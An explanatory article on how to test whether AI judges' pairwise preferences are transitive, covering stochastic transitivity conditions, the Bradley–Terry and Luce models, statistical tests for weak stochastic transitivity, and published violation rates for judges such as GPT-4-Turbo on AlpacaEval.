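# Testing AI judges for transitivity and context-dependent preference violations

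## What does it mean for an AI judge's preferences to be consistent?

An AI judge is a language model that scores answers to a prompt or chooses between them. Developers use AI judges to evaluate open-ended tasks, such as drafting a letter or explaining code, which have many acceptable answers and no answer key. Humans can also rate the answers, but human rating is expensive and does not scale.

The verdicts are used mainly to rank models and to train them. Leaderboards such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have a judge compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, then rank the models by win rate, the share of comparisons each one wins. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) points out that this procedure assumes the verdicts are transitive, meaning that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If it prefers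 C to A instead, the three preferences form a cycle, and the ranking can change with the choice of baseline. In training, preference verdicts from people or AI judges are used to fit reward models, whose scores further training then maximises. Because a reward model gives each answer a single number, it cannot reproduce a cycle either.

Psychologists and economists have asked since the 1950s whether people's choices are consistent in this sense. Researchers who test AI judges largely use the same conditions for consistency.

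### Three judging formats

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) classifies judging as pointwise, pairwise, or listwise, depending on whether the prompt contains one, two, or more candidate answers. The judge can score each candidate, rank them, or select the best. Formats and outputs combine fairly freely, so a pairwise judge may either name the better answer or score both in one reply.

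A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the verdict a user reads is either the most likely word or a random draw. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the most likely score with the average score, weighted by these probabilities, and found that the average agreed better with human preferences in 92 of 120 cases. Much of the difference came from ties. When GPT-4o scored answers separately on a nine-point scale, the two answers got the same most likely score in 17% of the pairs in RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known human preferences. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 35%.

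Ties are one reason to prefer direct comparison to scoring, but fixed scores guarantee a consistent order and pairwise comparisons don't. A pairwise judge compares each pair separately, so it can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pairwise judging also introduces position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual precaution is to ask about each pair in both orders and average the results.

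### Choice probabilities

In its classical form, transitivity describes fixed preferences. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, note that this makes it awkward to apply to language models, which can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, observed that people also often vary their answers when offered the same choice repeatedly, even when their tastes have not changed. He therefore defined a person as preferring x to y if they choose x more than half the time.

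For an AI judge, the corresponding quantity is the choice probability p_AB, the probability that the judge picks answer A over answer B. If ties aren't allowed, p_AB + p_BA = 1. Song and colleagues estimated it by showing a model each pair ten times in each order, with different random seeds, and counting the choices. Xu and colleagues calculated it from the model's probability distribution over the two possible verdicts, averaging over both orders.

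The second method depends on what the judge writes before its verdict. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o explain its reasoning before naming the better of two answers on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its verdict distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.002, compared with 0.065 without the explanation. The explanation commits the judge to one line of reasoning before it gives its verdict, and a different explanation might have led to a different verdict. A probability of 0.99 from a single reply of this kind therefore doesn't prove that the judge would choose the same answer 99 times in 100.

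### From weak transitivity to the product rule

The mildest condition on choice probabilities is weak stochastic transitivity (WST), which requires that for any three answers, if p_AB ≥ 1/2 and p_BC ≥ 1/2, then p_AC ≥ 1/2. If "A is at least as good as B" means p_AB ≥ 1/2, WST holds exactly when this relation is a ranking, possibly with ties (Toyoda, 2026, *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*). If A beats B and B beats C more than half the time, even an exact tie between A and C breaks WST, because C would be at least as good as A, and A better than B, while C loses to B.

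Tversky's paper shows how a sensible-looking rule can fail even this test. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are noisy. When two applicants are within three IQ points of each other, the employer hires the more experienced one, and otherwise the brighter one. Suppose there are three applicants, each slightly brighter and slightly less experienced than the one before. The first beats the second and the second beats the third on experience, but the third beats the first on intelligence because the two small gaps add up to more than three points. A judge that compared accuracy first and used style to decide close calls could produce the same kind of cycle.

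To test whether real people do this, Tversky built five gambles, running from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 (gamble e). He showed the payoffs as numbers but the chances only as shaded sectors of a disc, so that small differences in probability were easy to ignore. Over five weekly sessions, eight Harvard undergraduates each chose between every pair 20 times. One chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight violated WST, five of them by a statistically significant margin. Tversky had picked these eight from 18 volunteers because they showed signs of the pattern in a first session, so the experiment shows that stable cycles can occur, but not how common they are.

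WST uses only which side of one half each probability falls on. Stronger conditions also use the margins.

| Condition | What it requires of p_AC when p_AB and p_BC are at least 1/2 | If p_AB = 0.6 and p_BC = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) | at least 1/2 | at least 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least the smaller of the two | at least 0.6 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) | at least the larger of the two | at least 0.8 |
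| Bradley–Terry product rule | odds equal to the product of the two odds | exactly 0.857 |

Some authors use slightly stricter versions. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023), the source of the numerical example, requires p_AC to be strictly above 0.6 for moderate transitivity and strictly above 0.8 for strong transitivity. Finite data could hardly distinguish the versions of moderate transitivity, as He and Natenzon note.

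The last row of the table comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a score s and sets

p_AB = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

The odds of A over B, p_AB / (1 − p_AB), are then e^(s_A − s_B), and their logarithm is the difference between the two scores. Score differences add along a chain of comparisons, so the odds multiply. In the example, the odds of A over B are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and those of B over C are 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds of A over C must therefore be 1.5 × 4 = 6, which makes p_AC = 6/7, or about 0.857. The first two probabilities determine the third without a direct comparison of A and C.

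Each condition implies the weaker ones. If both odds are at least 1, their product is at least as large as either of them, so the product rule implies SST. SST implies moderate transitivity because the larger of two probabilities is at least the smaller, and moderate transitivity implies WST because the smaller is at least 1/2. The reverse implications fail. With 0.6 and 0.8 as before, p_AC = 0.55 satisfies only WST, 0.7 satisfies moderate transitivity but not SST, and 0.9 satisfies SST but not the product rule.

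R. Duncan Luce wrote the product rule in another form in 1959: p_AB × p_BC × p_CA = p_AC × p_CB × p_BA. The left side is the probability that three independent choices, one for each pair, form a cycle in one direction, and the right side is the probability of a cycle in the other direction. Both are about 0.069 in the example, so a judge that obeys every condition in the table would still produce a cycle in about 14% of trials if it compared each pair only once. Cycles in single verdicts are therefore not enough to show that a judge's preferences are inconsistent.

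### How strict a standard is reasonable?

The four conditions correspond to increasingly strong claims about scores. WST holds exactly when each answer can be given a score such that the higher-scoring answer wins more than half the time and answers with equal scores split evenly. He and Natenzon proved that moderate transitivity corresponds to a condition between WST and SST, in which the choice probability depends on the difference in value between two answers divided by a distance between them. The distance measures how unlike the answers are, and unlike answers are harder to compare. SST holds exactly when the probability of choosing an answer depends only on the two scores, rising with its own score and falling with the other's. The product rule also requires the probability to follow the Bradley–Terry curve.

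That distance matters because SST often fails for good reasons. In an old example, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell, and prefers it to the first without hesitation but still cannot choose between it and the pony. Under SST, the child would have to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony just as readily. The psychologists Tversky and Russo found the same pattern in 1969 when they asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape and 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. Under SST, the second figure would also have to be at least 85%.

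Language models come in families of near-copies, so the same thing should happen to them. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) looks for this effect in Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry scores to votes by people. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. This breaks the product rule, but voters still clearly preferred the 70B model.

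A judge may therefore violate SST or the product rule only because some pairs are easier for it to tell apart than others. But if it violates WST, no ranking, even one with ties, can match both its majority choices and its even splits.

Moderate transitivity is the least familiar of the conditions, but it is much more informative than WST. Suppose a judge chooses A over B and B over C 95% of the time each. WST would still hold if the judge chose A over C only 51% of the time, which most people would find very odd. He and Natenzon also counted how many orders each condition allows. If three options satisfy WST and all their choice probabilities differ, the three winning probabilities can be ordered by size in six ways. Moderate transitivity allows four of these, and SST allows two. With five options, moderate transitivity rules out more than 16 of every 17 orders that WST allows.

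### Menus of three or more answers

So far we have only considered comparisons between pairs of answers. When a judge picks the best of several answers, we can also ask whether the presence of a third answer affects its choice between the first two. The set of answers the judge chooses from is called the menu, and two conditions limit how a consistent judge's choice may change when answers are added to it.

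Regularity requires that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is stricter, and requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. For example, if a judge chooses A over B with probability 0.6, the odds are 1.5, and IIA requires them to stay at 1.5 when C is added.

- If the judge now picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the odds of A over B are still 1.5, and both conditions hold.
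- With 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 the odds have risen to 2.5 and IIA fails. Regularity survives, because neither A nor B has gained.
- With 0.65, 0.15 and 0.20, A has gained from the arrival of a competitor, and regularity fails too.

The last case is the aim of a decoy, an option clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B.

IIA goes back to Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), where it follows from his choice axiom. The axiom, as stated in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024), is that the probability of choosing A from a menu equals the probability of choosing A from any subset that contains it, times the probability that the choice from the full menu falls within that subset. Since the second factor cannot exceed 1, adding options to a menu cannot raise A's probability, so the axiom implies regularity.

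The same formula shows why comparisons of two answers cannot test the axiom. Both the axiom and regularity relate a judge's choices from one menu to its choices from a smaller menu inside it. The only smaller menu inside {A, B} that contains A is A alone, and a judge with one option always chooses it. The axiom then reduces to p_AB = 1 × p_AB and regularity to p_AB ≤ 1, which are both true for any judge.

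The economist Gerard Debreu gave the classic objection to Luce's axiom in 1960, using a choice between a piece by Debussy and two recordings of one Beethoven symphony under different conductors. To take simple numbers, suppose a listener is evenly split over every pair. All the odds are then 1, so the product rule holds. Under IIA, the listener would choose each record a third of the time when all three are on offer. But a listener who is really choosing between Debussy and Beethoven would choose the Debussy half the time and each Beethoven recording a quarter of the time. The odds of the Debussy over either recording would double to 2, a violation of IIA that can't be detected from the pairwise choices alone.

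Pairwise data can still count against IIA indirectly. Within a single menu of three answers, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C always equal the odds of A over C. If the odds from separate pairs do not multiply in this way, no set of probabilities for the three-answer menu can match all of them, so IIA must fail once all three answers appear together. If the pairwise odds do multiply in this way, IIA may still fail.

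Leaderboards with a fixed baseline collect even less evidence about consistency. If a judge compares A, B and C only with a baseline D, the data contain no closed loop of comparisons. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that any results from this arrangement would fit Luce's model. Adding the menu {A, B, C} makes it possible to detect a violation. If A does better than B against the baseline, but the judge picks B more often than A from the menu, no single set of scores can account for both results. To test whether the judge's preferences support a ranking, an evaluator therefore needs more comparisons than are required to produce the ranking.

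### Answers to one prompt and averages over many

Every condition above can be applied to either answers or models. At the answer level, A, B and C are three answers to one prompt, and p_AB is the probability that the judge picks A over B. At the model level, they are three language models, and the relevant number is a win rate, which Xu and colleagues define as the judge's average preference over all the prompts in a test set. A judge that satisfies a condition at one level may not satisfy it at the other.

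Suppose a test has three prompts and the judge's preferences are transitive on each. It ranks the models A, B, C on the first prompt, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. Model A then beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The win rates form a cycle although no single ranking does. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. Here the cycle arises because the models are good at different things, so it isn't evidence that the judge is inconsistent.

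Averaging over prompts can also hide inconsistency. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on one prompt, and reverses all three preferences on another, every win rate is exactly one half. A milder form of this seems to have occurred in the tests by Xu and colleagues, where GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on some individual instructions but none in the win rates among 20 models.

Averaging win rates across prompts breaks the product rule especially easily, even when the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly on each prompt. Suppose that on one prompt A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.9 each, so A must beat C with probability 0.988. On a second prompt, all three answers are equally good. The average win rates are then 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.744 for A over C. The product rule would require 0.845 for A over C, so no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits these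 averages.

Which level matters depends on how the preferences are used. A leaderboard needs model-level win rates that fit one order, but it can tolerate some cycles on individual prompts. A reward model scores an answer given its prompt, so it relies on the answer-level conditions. This is why Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesize that the failure they found in Chatbot Arena's model scores also affects reward models.

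## How can transitivity be tested when a judge's answers vary?

WST is a condition on choice probabilities, but an evaluator usually has only a set of verdicts. If a judge has compared each pair of answers only once, the number of cycles in its verdicts is a poor guide to whether it satisfies WST. Cycles occur by chance even when a judge satisfies WST, and a judge that violates it often produces none.

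### Why counting cycles does not work

If a judge compares each pair once and the three verdicts are independent, the chance of a cycle is the sum of the chances for its two directions:

p_AB × p_BC × p_CA + p_BA × p_CB × p_AC.

For a judge that flips a coin each time, this is 1/8 + 1/8, or 25%. Suppose another judge ranks the answers A, B, C and picks the higher-ranked one with probability 0.6 in every pair. The first product is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the second is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096, so this judge produces a cycle 24% of the time. That is almost as often as the coin-flipping judge, even though its choice probabilities satisfy both WST and SST. If it picks the higher-ranked answer with probability 0.9, the rate falls to 9%.

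A judge that picks the better answer with probability p in every pair forms a cycle among three answers with probability p(1 − p). *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) derives the same expected share of cyclic triples for any number of items. The paper studies Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, which equals 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. With many items, such a judge's coefficient approaches 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is 0.64 for p = 0.9 but only 0.04 for p = 0.6. A low coefficient may therefore only mean that the judge has trouble telling the answers apart.

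Cycle rates can even put two judges in the wrong order. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the amounts by which p_AB, p_BC and p_CA exceed one half, with negative values for shortfalls. Multiplying out the formula above gives

chance of a cycle = 1/4 + d₁d₂ + d₂d₃ + d₃d₁.

A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 0.6 each violates WST and produces cycles 28% of the time, while a judge with p_AB = p_BC = 0.9 and p_AC = 0.51 satisfies WST but produces cycles 40% of the time. If moderate transitivity holds for three answers, the chance of a cycle is at most 25%, so a rate reliably above that is evidence against moderate transitivity, though not against WST.

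Repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict doesn't solve the problem either. A judge with no preference among five answers chooses either answer in a pair with probability one half, which satisfies WST. With an odd number of repeats, each of the ten majority verdicts is still a coin flip, and only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns of verdicts form a ranking. The evaluator would find at least one cycle 88% of the time, regardless of the number of repeats.

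*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) found the same weakness in human data. It examined 54 data sets, one for each of 18 people on each of three sets of gambles. Two of the data sets that violated WST significantly had only two cyclic triples of majorities, while three others had four cyclic triples each and still fitted WST well. This can happen because the number of cycles doesn't reflect how far each majority is from an even split.

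### Tests that assume WST holds

A proper test checks whether choice probabilities that satisfy WST could plausibly have produced the observed counts. The standard one is a likelihood-ratio test, which Iverson and Falmagne (1985) developed in *Statistical issues in measurement*. Its null hypothesis is that WST holds. The test finds the choice probabilities that make the data most likely, first without any restriction and then under WST, and compares the two likelihoods. If the majorities form a ranking, the likelihoods are equal and the data provide no evidence against WST. If the majorities form a cycle, the likelihood under WST is lower, and the test rejects WST when the difference is large enough.

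It is hard to decide how large a violation must be to count as statistically significant. For three answers, the possible choice probabilities fill a cube, and WST allows six of its eight smaller cubes. The allowed region has corners and dents, so the usual chi-square tables give the wrong cutoff. Tversky tried to correct for this in his gambling experiment, the most famous evidence for stable cycles in people, but did not succeed. Regenwetter and colleagues report that when Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data with a suitable cutoff, only one of his violations remained statistically significant.

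Later researchers often skipped the joint test and tested each pair separately, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Some also tested for only one particular cycle. Five options allow 20 possible cycles of three, so not finding that one cycle leaves WST largely untested.

Even the correct joint test misses most real violations unless there are many comparisons. For three answers, it in effect requires the win rate on every link in the cycle to be significantly above one half. At the usual 5% level, with 20 comparisons per pair, that means about 14 wins on each link. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 0.6 each. It will reach 14 wins on any one link about a quarter of the time, and on all three less than 2% of the time. Even with 100 comparisons per pair, the test would detect this cycle only about a quarter of the time.

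A result of "no significant violation" is therefore likely whether or not the judge is consistent. In the human data, the joint test rejected WST in three of the 54 sets, about as many as expected from false alarms alone, but this by itself is weak evidence for WST. The majorities provide stronger evidence because they formed a strict ranking in 44 of the 54 sets, while random majorities over five options would do so only 12% of the time.

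### Tests that assume WST fails

An evaluator who wants to rely on a ranking needs positive evidence for WST. Toyoda obtains it by swapping the null and alternative hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes that WST does not hold, so rejecting it supports WST.

The test goes round each triple of answers in a circle. Let r₁ be the share of comparisons in which answer 1 beat answer 2, r₂ the share in which 2 beat 3, and r₃ the share in which 3 beat 1. WST fails if the three underlying probabilities are all at least one half or all at most one half, unless all three are exactly one half. The test measures how strongly the data count against each of these cases. If the judge compared each pair n times, the evidence that a share x differs from one half is

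D(x) = 2n [x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2 − 2x)].

The first kind of failure would require every share below one half to rise to one half, so the evidence against it is the sum of D over those shares. The evidence against the second kind is the sum of D over the shares above one half. Each triple's value is the smaller of the two sums, and the test statistic is the smallest value over all triples. It measures the strength of the evidence against the most plausible violation.

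For example, suppose that in 100 comparisons per pair, answer 1 beats answer 2 in 65%, answer 2 beats answer 3 in 60%, and answer 1 beats answer 3 in 70%. The shares around the cycle (1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 1) are then 0.65, 0.60 and 0.30. The two shares above one half contribute 9.1 and 4.0, which sum to 13.2 before rounding, and the one below contributes 16.5. The test statistic is the smaller total, 13.2. This is well above the 5% cutoff of about 4.23, so the data support WST.

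The statistic is proportional to the number of comparisons. The same shares would give 3.95 with 30 comparisons per pair, which is not enough, and 5.27 with 40, which is. (A share of 65% isn't actually possible with 30 comparisons. With 19 wins for answer 1 over answer 2 the statistic would be 3.37, and with 20 it would be 4.61, so one verdict would decide the result.)

The cutoff comes from the null case that is hardest to tell from WST. Two of the three probabilities are exactly one half, and the third is 0 or 1. In large samples the statistic then behaves like a sum of two squared normal variables, each of which counts only when it is negative. The cutoff c at level α solves

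½ P(χ²₁ > c) + ¼ P(χ²₂ > c) = α,

where χ²₁ and χ²₂ are chi-square variables with one and two degrees of freedom. It is about 2.95 at the 10% level and 7.29 at the 1% level.

The cutoff is the same for three answers as for 300. Testing many triples usually requires a stricter cutoff, because each triple is another chance of a false alarm. Here, though, a false alarm means declaring WST supported when some triple violates it. The smallest value exceeds the cutoff only if the violating triple's own value does, so adding triples cannot make a false alarm more likely. Toyoda also shows that the worst-case chance of a false alarm stays the same. If every added answer always loses to the original three, and the added answers form a clear ranking among themselves, the new triples never affect the result.

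The drawback is that even a consistent judge must pass on every triple. Near-ties are the main obstacle. If a judge finds answers 1 and 2 equally good but clearly prefers both to answer 3, the test can still support WST, because WST holds whichever of the two is ahead. If answers 1 and 2 are nearly tied and so are answers 2 and 3, a tiny change in two probabilities could create a violation, so the statistic stays small. A judge that is indifferent among all the answers satisfies WST but will almost never pass.

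Toyoda's test also requires independent comparisons and the same number of them for every pair, which rules out most leaderboard data. It covers only WST, and Toyoda leaves a test for SST to future work. The simulations used 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, and the false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% even in the hardest case.

*On testing transitivity in online preference learning* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) describes an earlier method that tests for WST as the data come in. The method repeats each comparison until there is enough evidence of which answer wins more than half the time, then checks the results for cycles. It limits both false rejections and false acceptances of WST, so it can provide evidence for WST as well as against it. It also skips some comparisons. For instance, if answer 2 beats both 1 and 3, the result between 1 and 3 cannot create a cycle among the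 three.

To guarantee an answer within a reasonable number of comparisons, this method must assume that no choice probability is within some margin h of one half. In the worst case, the number of comparisons grows with 1/h². With h = 0.01 and error rates of 5%, the basic version needed about 5,500 comparisons on average to confirm WST for four items and about 52,000 for eight. When Toyoda's simulations included exact ties, which break the assumption, the method's false-alarm rate rose well above 5% and kept rising with more data. But when the assumption held and the better item won 55% of the time, the method generally detected WST more often than Toyoda's test did.

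Haddenhorst and colleagues also proved that no procedure of this kind can test moderate or strong transitivity with a finite expected number of comparisons in every case. Testing either condition requires comparing two unknown probabilities, which can be arbitrarily close to each other even when neither is near one half.

### Mixtures of rankings and Bayes factors

All of these tests define a preference as a majority of choices. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that this confuses inconsistent preferences with changing ones. In their alternative, the mixture model, a person has a strict ranking at every moment, but the ranking can change. The probability of choosing A over B is then the total probability of the rankings that put A above B.

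The model puts its own limit on choice probabilities. Any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C. The first two must occur together with probability at least p_AB + p_BC − 1, so

p_AB + p_BC − p_AC ≤ 1.

For up to five options, checking this inequality for every ordered triple fully tests the mixture model. With more options, a full test needs additional conditions, and the total grows quickly, reaching 87,472 for seven options.

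Neither the mixture model nor WST implies the other. If p_AB = p_BC = 0.95 and p_AC = 0.51, WST holds, but the mixture model fails because it requires p_AC to be at least 0.90. If p_AB = p_BC = 0.6 and p_AC = 0.4, WST fails, but a mixture of rankings can produce these probabilities. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore recommend dropping WST as a test of whether individual preferences are transitive. Their argument is strong if the question is whether a person is irrational. An evaluator who wants to rank answers still needs WST, because no ranking can match a cycle of majorities, whatever caused the cycle.

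The two models can be compared using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by its probability under another. Song and colleagues compared each model, WST and the mixture model, with an unrestricted model that allows any choice probabilities. They counted a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive. Dividing one model's factor by the other's shows which fits better.

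A Bayes factor can in principle support either side, unlike a test with a single null hypothesis, but how much support it can give depends on the number of options. If the unrestricted model treats all choice probabilities as equally likely beforehand, a restricted model's factor can't exceed 1 divided by the share of possibilities it allows. WST allows 75% of them for three options, so its factor can't exceed 1.33 even if the data fit perfectly. For four options the limit is 2.67. For five, WST allows 12% and the mixture model 5%, so the limits rise to about 8 and 20. An evaluator who uses this method with three or four answers could therefore find substantial evidence against WST but not for it.

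### Choices between gambles and moral principles

Researchers have applied these models to language models in two studies. Both studies examined the language models' own choices, not their grading of answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI judges.

Song and colleagues tested ten Llama models from Meta, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half were chat or instruct models, trained further to follow instructions. The models chose between gambles from five sets of five, and three of the sets were based on Tversky's. The researchers wrote each question in six formats, giving the chances as fractions or percentages and the prizes as plain numbers, with the word "dollars", or with a dollar sign. Each model chose 20 times between each pair in each format, for a total of 60,000 choices across the ten models.

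Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors were substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture model and one against WST. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six came from questions that combined percentages with dollar signs, so the wording of a question can affect the result even when its content stays the same.

Song and colleagues suggest that the extra training of the chat and instruct models may have caused the violations. Results for the base models consistently favoured the mixture model, but this could reflect position bias or indifference as easily as stable preferences. A model that always picks the first gamble listed will choose each gamble exactly half the time once the two orders are combined. Probabilities of one half for every pair fit the mixture model well, as if every ranking were equally likely.

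The second study, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), used newer models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model read pairs of short scenes, such as a man stopping his wife from leaving home or a woman spraying graffiti on a courthouse, and chose the morally worse one. Each scene showed a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and avoiding physical harm. The scenes were divided into six groups, from the most to the least severe, and the models saw every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities for each model, or 60 sets in all.

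The researchers switched off reasoning and read the probabilities of the two possible replies directly from each model's output distribution, so they could check whether each set met the conditions without a statistical test. WST held in 36 of the 60 sets, far more than chance would produce, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of majorities over seven options form a ranking. But the preferences were often weak. Only eight sets still fitted a single ranking when the favoured reply needed a probability of at least 0.9, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. The mixture model held in 13 sets.

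The rankings also depended heavily on the order of the scenes. Wasson and colleagues kept the two orders separate, and in 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the scenes changed either the ranking or the pattern of violations. In one case, Grok's ranking almost completely reversed, as it would under position bias. Passing a transitivity test in one order is therefore weak evidence that a model is responding to the content.

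### When repeats are not independent

The statistical tests assume that every verdict is an independent draw. People can remember their earlier choices, so experimenters put unrelated questions between repeats of the same question. A language model that answers each question in a separate session has no such memory, but its verdicts can violate the assumption in other ways.

The simplest approach is to set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The model then always picks its most likely next word, so asking the same question 100 times should give the same verdict 100 times. Treating these as 100 separate observations makes the result look more certain than it is. If a judge compares three answers once per pair and its verdicts form a ranking, Toyoda's statistic is only 1.39. Counting each verdict four times adds no information but raises the statistic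 to 5.55, which is above the cutoff.

Temperature zero can also change the measured preference. Suppose a judge picks A over B with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when A comes second. Averaged over both orders, p_AB is 0.6. At temperature zero, A wins in the first order and loses in the second, so the averaged preference becomes an exact tie. The evaluator can avoid this by sampling at a higher temperature or by reading the probabilities directly. Reading probabilities directly works best for judges that give their verdict immediately, because written reasoning can fix the verdict before the probabilities are read.

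Partial duplication is harder to notice. Song and colleagues obtained their ten repeats by changing the random seed, the number that determines a model's random draws, but their published list contains one seed twice. If they ran the experiment with the seeds as printed, two of the ten repeats in each order were identical. That would matter little here, but evaluators who reuse stored verdicts could have the same problem on a larger scale.

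Repeats can also follow different probabilities. Evaluators usually collect half of a judge's verdicts on a pair in each order, and position bias makes the probability of preferring a given item depend on the order. With an equal split, the total varies less than the tests assume, which tends to make the tests conservative. Pooling verdicts from different prompts is riskier. Repeats on the same prompt share whatever is peculiar to it, so five repeats on each of 20 prompts are not equivalent to 100 independent comparisons if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about prompts in general.

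Pooling also changes which hypothesis the evaluator is testing. The average fits the mixture model if every prompt does, but it can also fit when no single prompt does. For WST, averaging can hide cycles or create them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both WST and the mixture model, with similar rankings of the seven principles. Gemini was one of the four, although none of its 12 sets had fitted the mixture model individually. The averaged rankings did not match the ranking in any individual set. An evaluator who wants to know whether a judge is consistent about individual answers therefore has to test each prompt separately and report how many pass.

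## How often do AI judges violate transitivity?

Published violation rates range from well under 1% to about 23% of answer triples, while coin flips would produce cycles in 25%. The studies count different things, and none of the three main ones statistically tested weak stochastic transitivity (WST). Some of their measures treat near-ties as violations or include cycles that arise by chance. Another mainly reflects how often a judge changes its verdict when the order of two answers is swapped.

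### Cycles and ties on AlpacaEval

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. They used four trios of models, and for each instruction the judge compared the three models' answers in pairs. One trio had wide gaps in strength (GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B and Mistral-7B), and another was closely matched (Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and an early GPT-4). The other two combined a wide gap with a narrow one. The judge saw each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four probabilities.

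Their main measure is the share of instructions on which the three preferences fit no ranking. They count any probability from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie, so each pair has three possible outcomes and three pairs have 27 possible patterns. Thirteen of these are rankings, with or without ties, and 14 are not. Only two of the 14 are strict cycles. The other 12 involve ties, as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. (Two patterns in the paper's printed list of 14 are rankings with B on top, apparently because of a misprinted symbol.) Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, count ties the same way with GPT-5 as the judge, so this choice also affects work on newer models.

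An appendix repeats the analysis without the tie band. Exact ties are rare, so nearly everything that remains is a strict cycle.

| Trio | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wide gaps | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Wide gap, then narrow | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Narrow gap, then wide | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
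| Two narrow gaps | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo looks much less transitive than GPT-4-Turbo only when the band around one half is applied. Without the band, GPT-4-Turbo violates transitivity on 43 of 3,220 triples of answers and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 42, or 1.3% each, so the gap in the headline figures comes from ties. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences reversed when the answers swapped places. Averaging over the two orders therefore leaves many of its preferences close to one half, inside the band.

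The band can also make a consistent judge count as violating transitivity. If p_AB = p_BC = 0.52 and p_AC = 0.54, the probabilities satisfy even the product rule, to two decimal places, but the band turns these into two ties and a win, which fit no ranking. The figures without the band are closer to a rate of WST violations, although they give a cycle of three 0.51 preferences the same weight as one of three 0.99 preferences. They also come from only four trios, and more than half of GPT-4-Turbo's violations occurred in the most closely matched trio.

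When GPT-4-Turbo judged 20 models, the win rates contained no strict cycle, partly because they were averaged over orders and calls. When the researchers kept only one randomly chosen call of the four for each comparison, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

### A soft measure that tests the product rule

Cycle counts ignore the size of each preference, so Xu and colleagues added a "soft" measure. It compares each observed preference probability in a triple with the one the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the other two.

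The prediction is easy to derive. Write L_AC and L_BC for the log-odds of A over C and of B over C, which the Bradley–Terry model sets equal to s_A − s_C and s_B − s_C. Subtracting the second from the first leaves s_A − s_B, so the predicted probability is

p_AB = 1 / (1 + e^−(L_AC − L_BC)).

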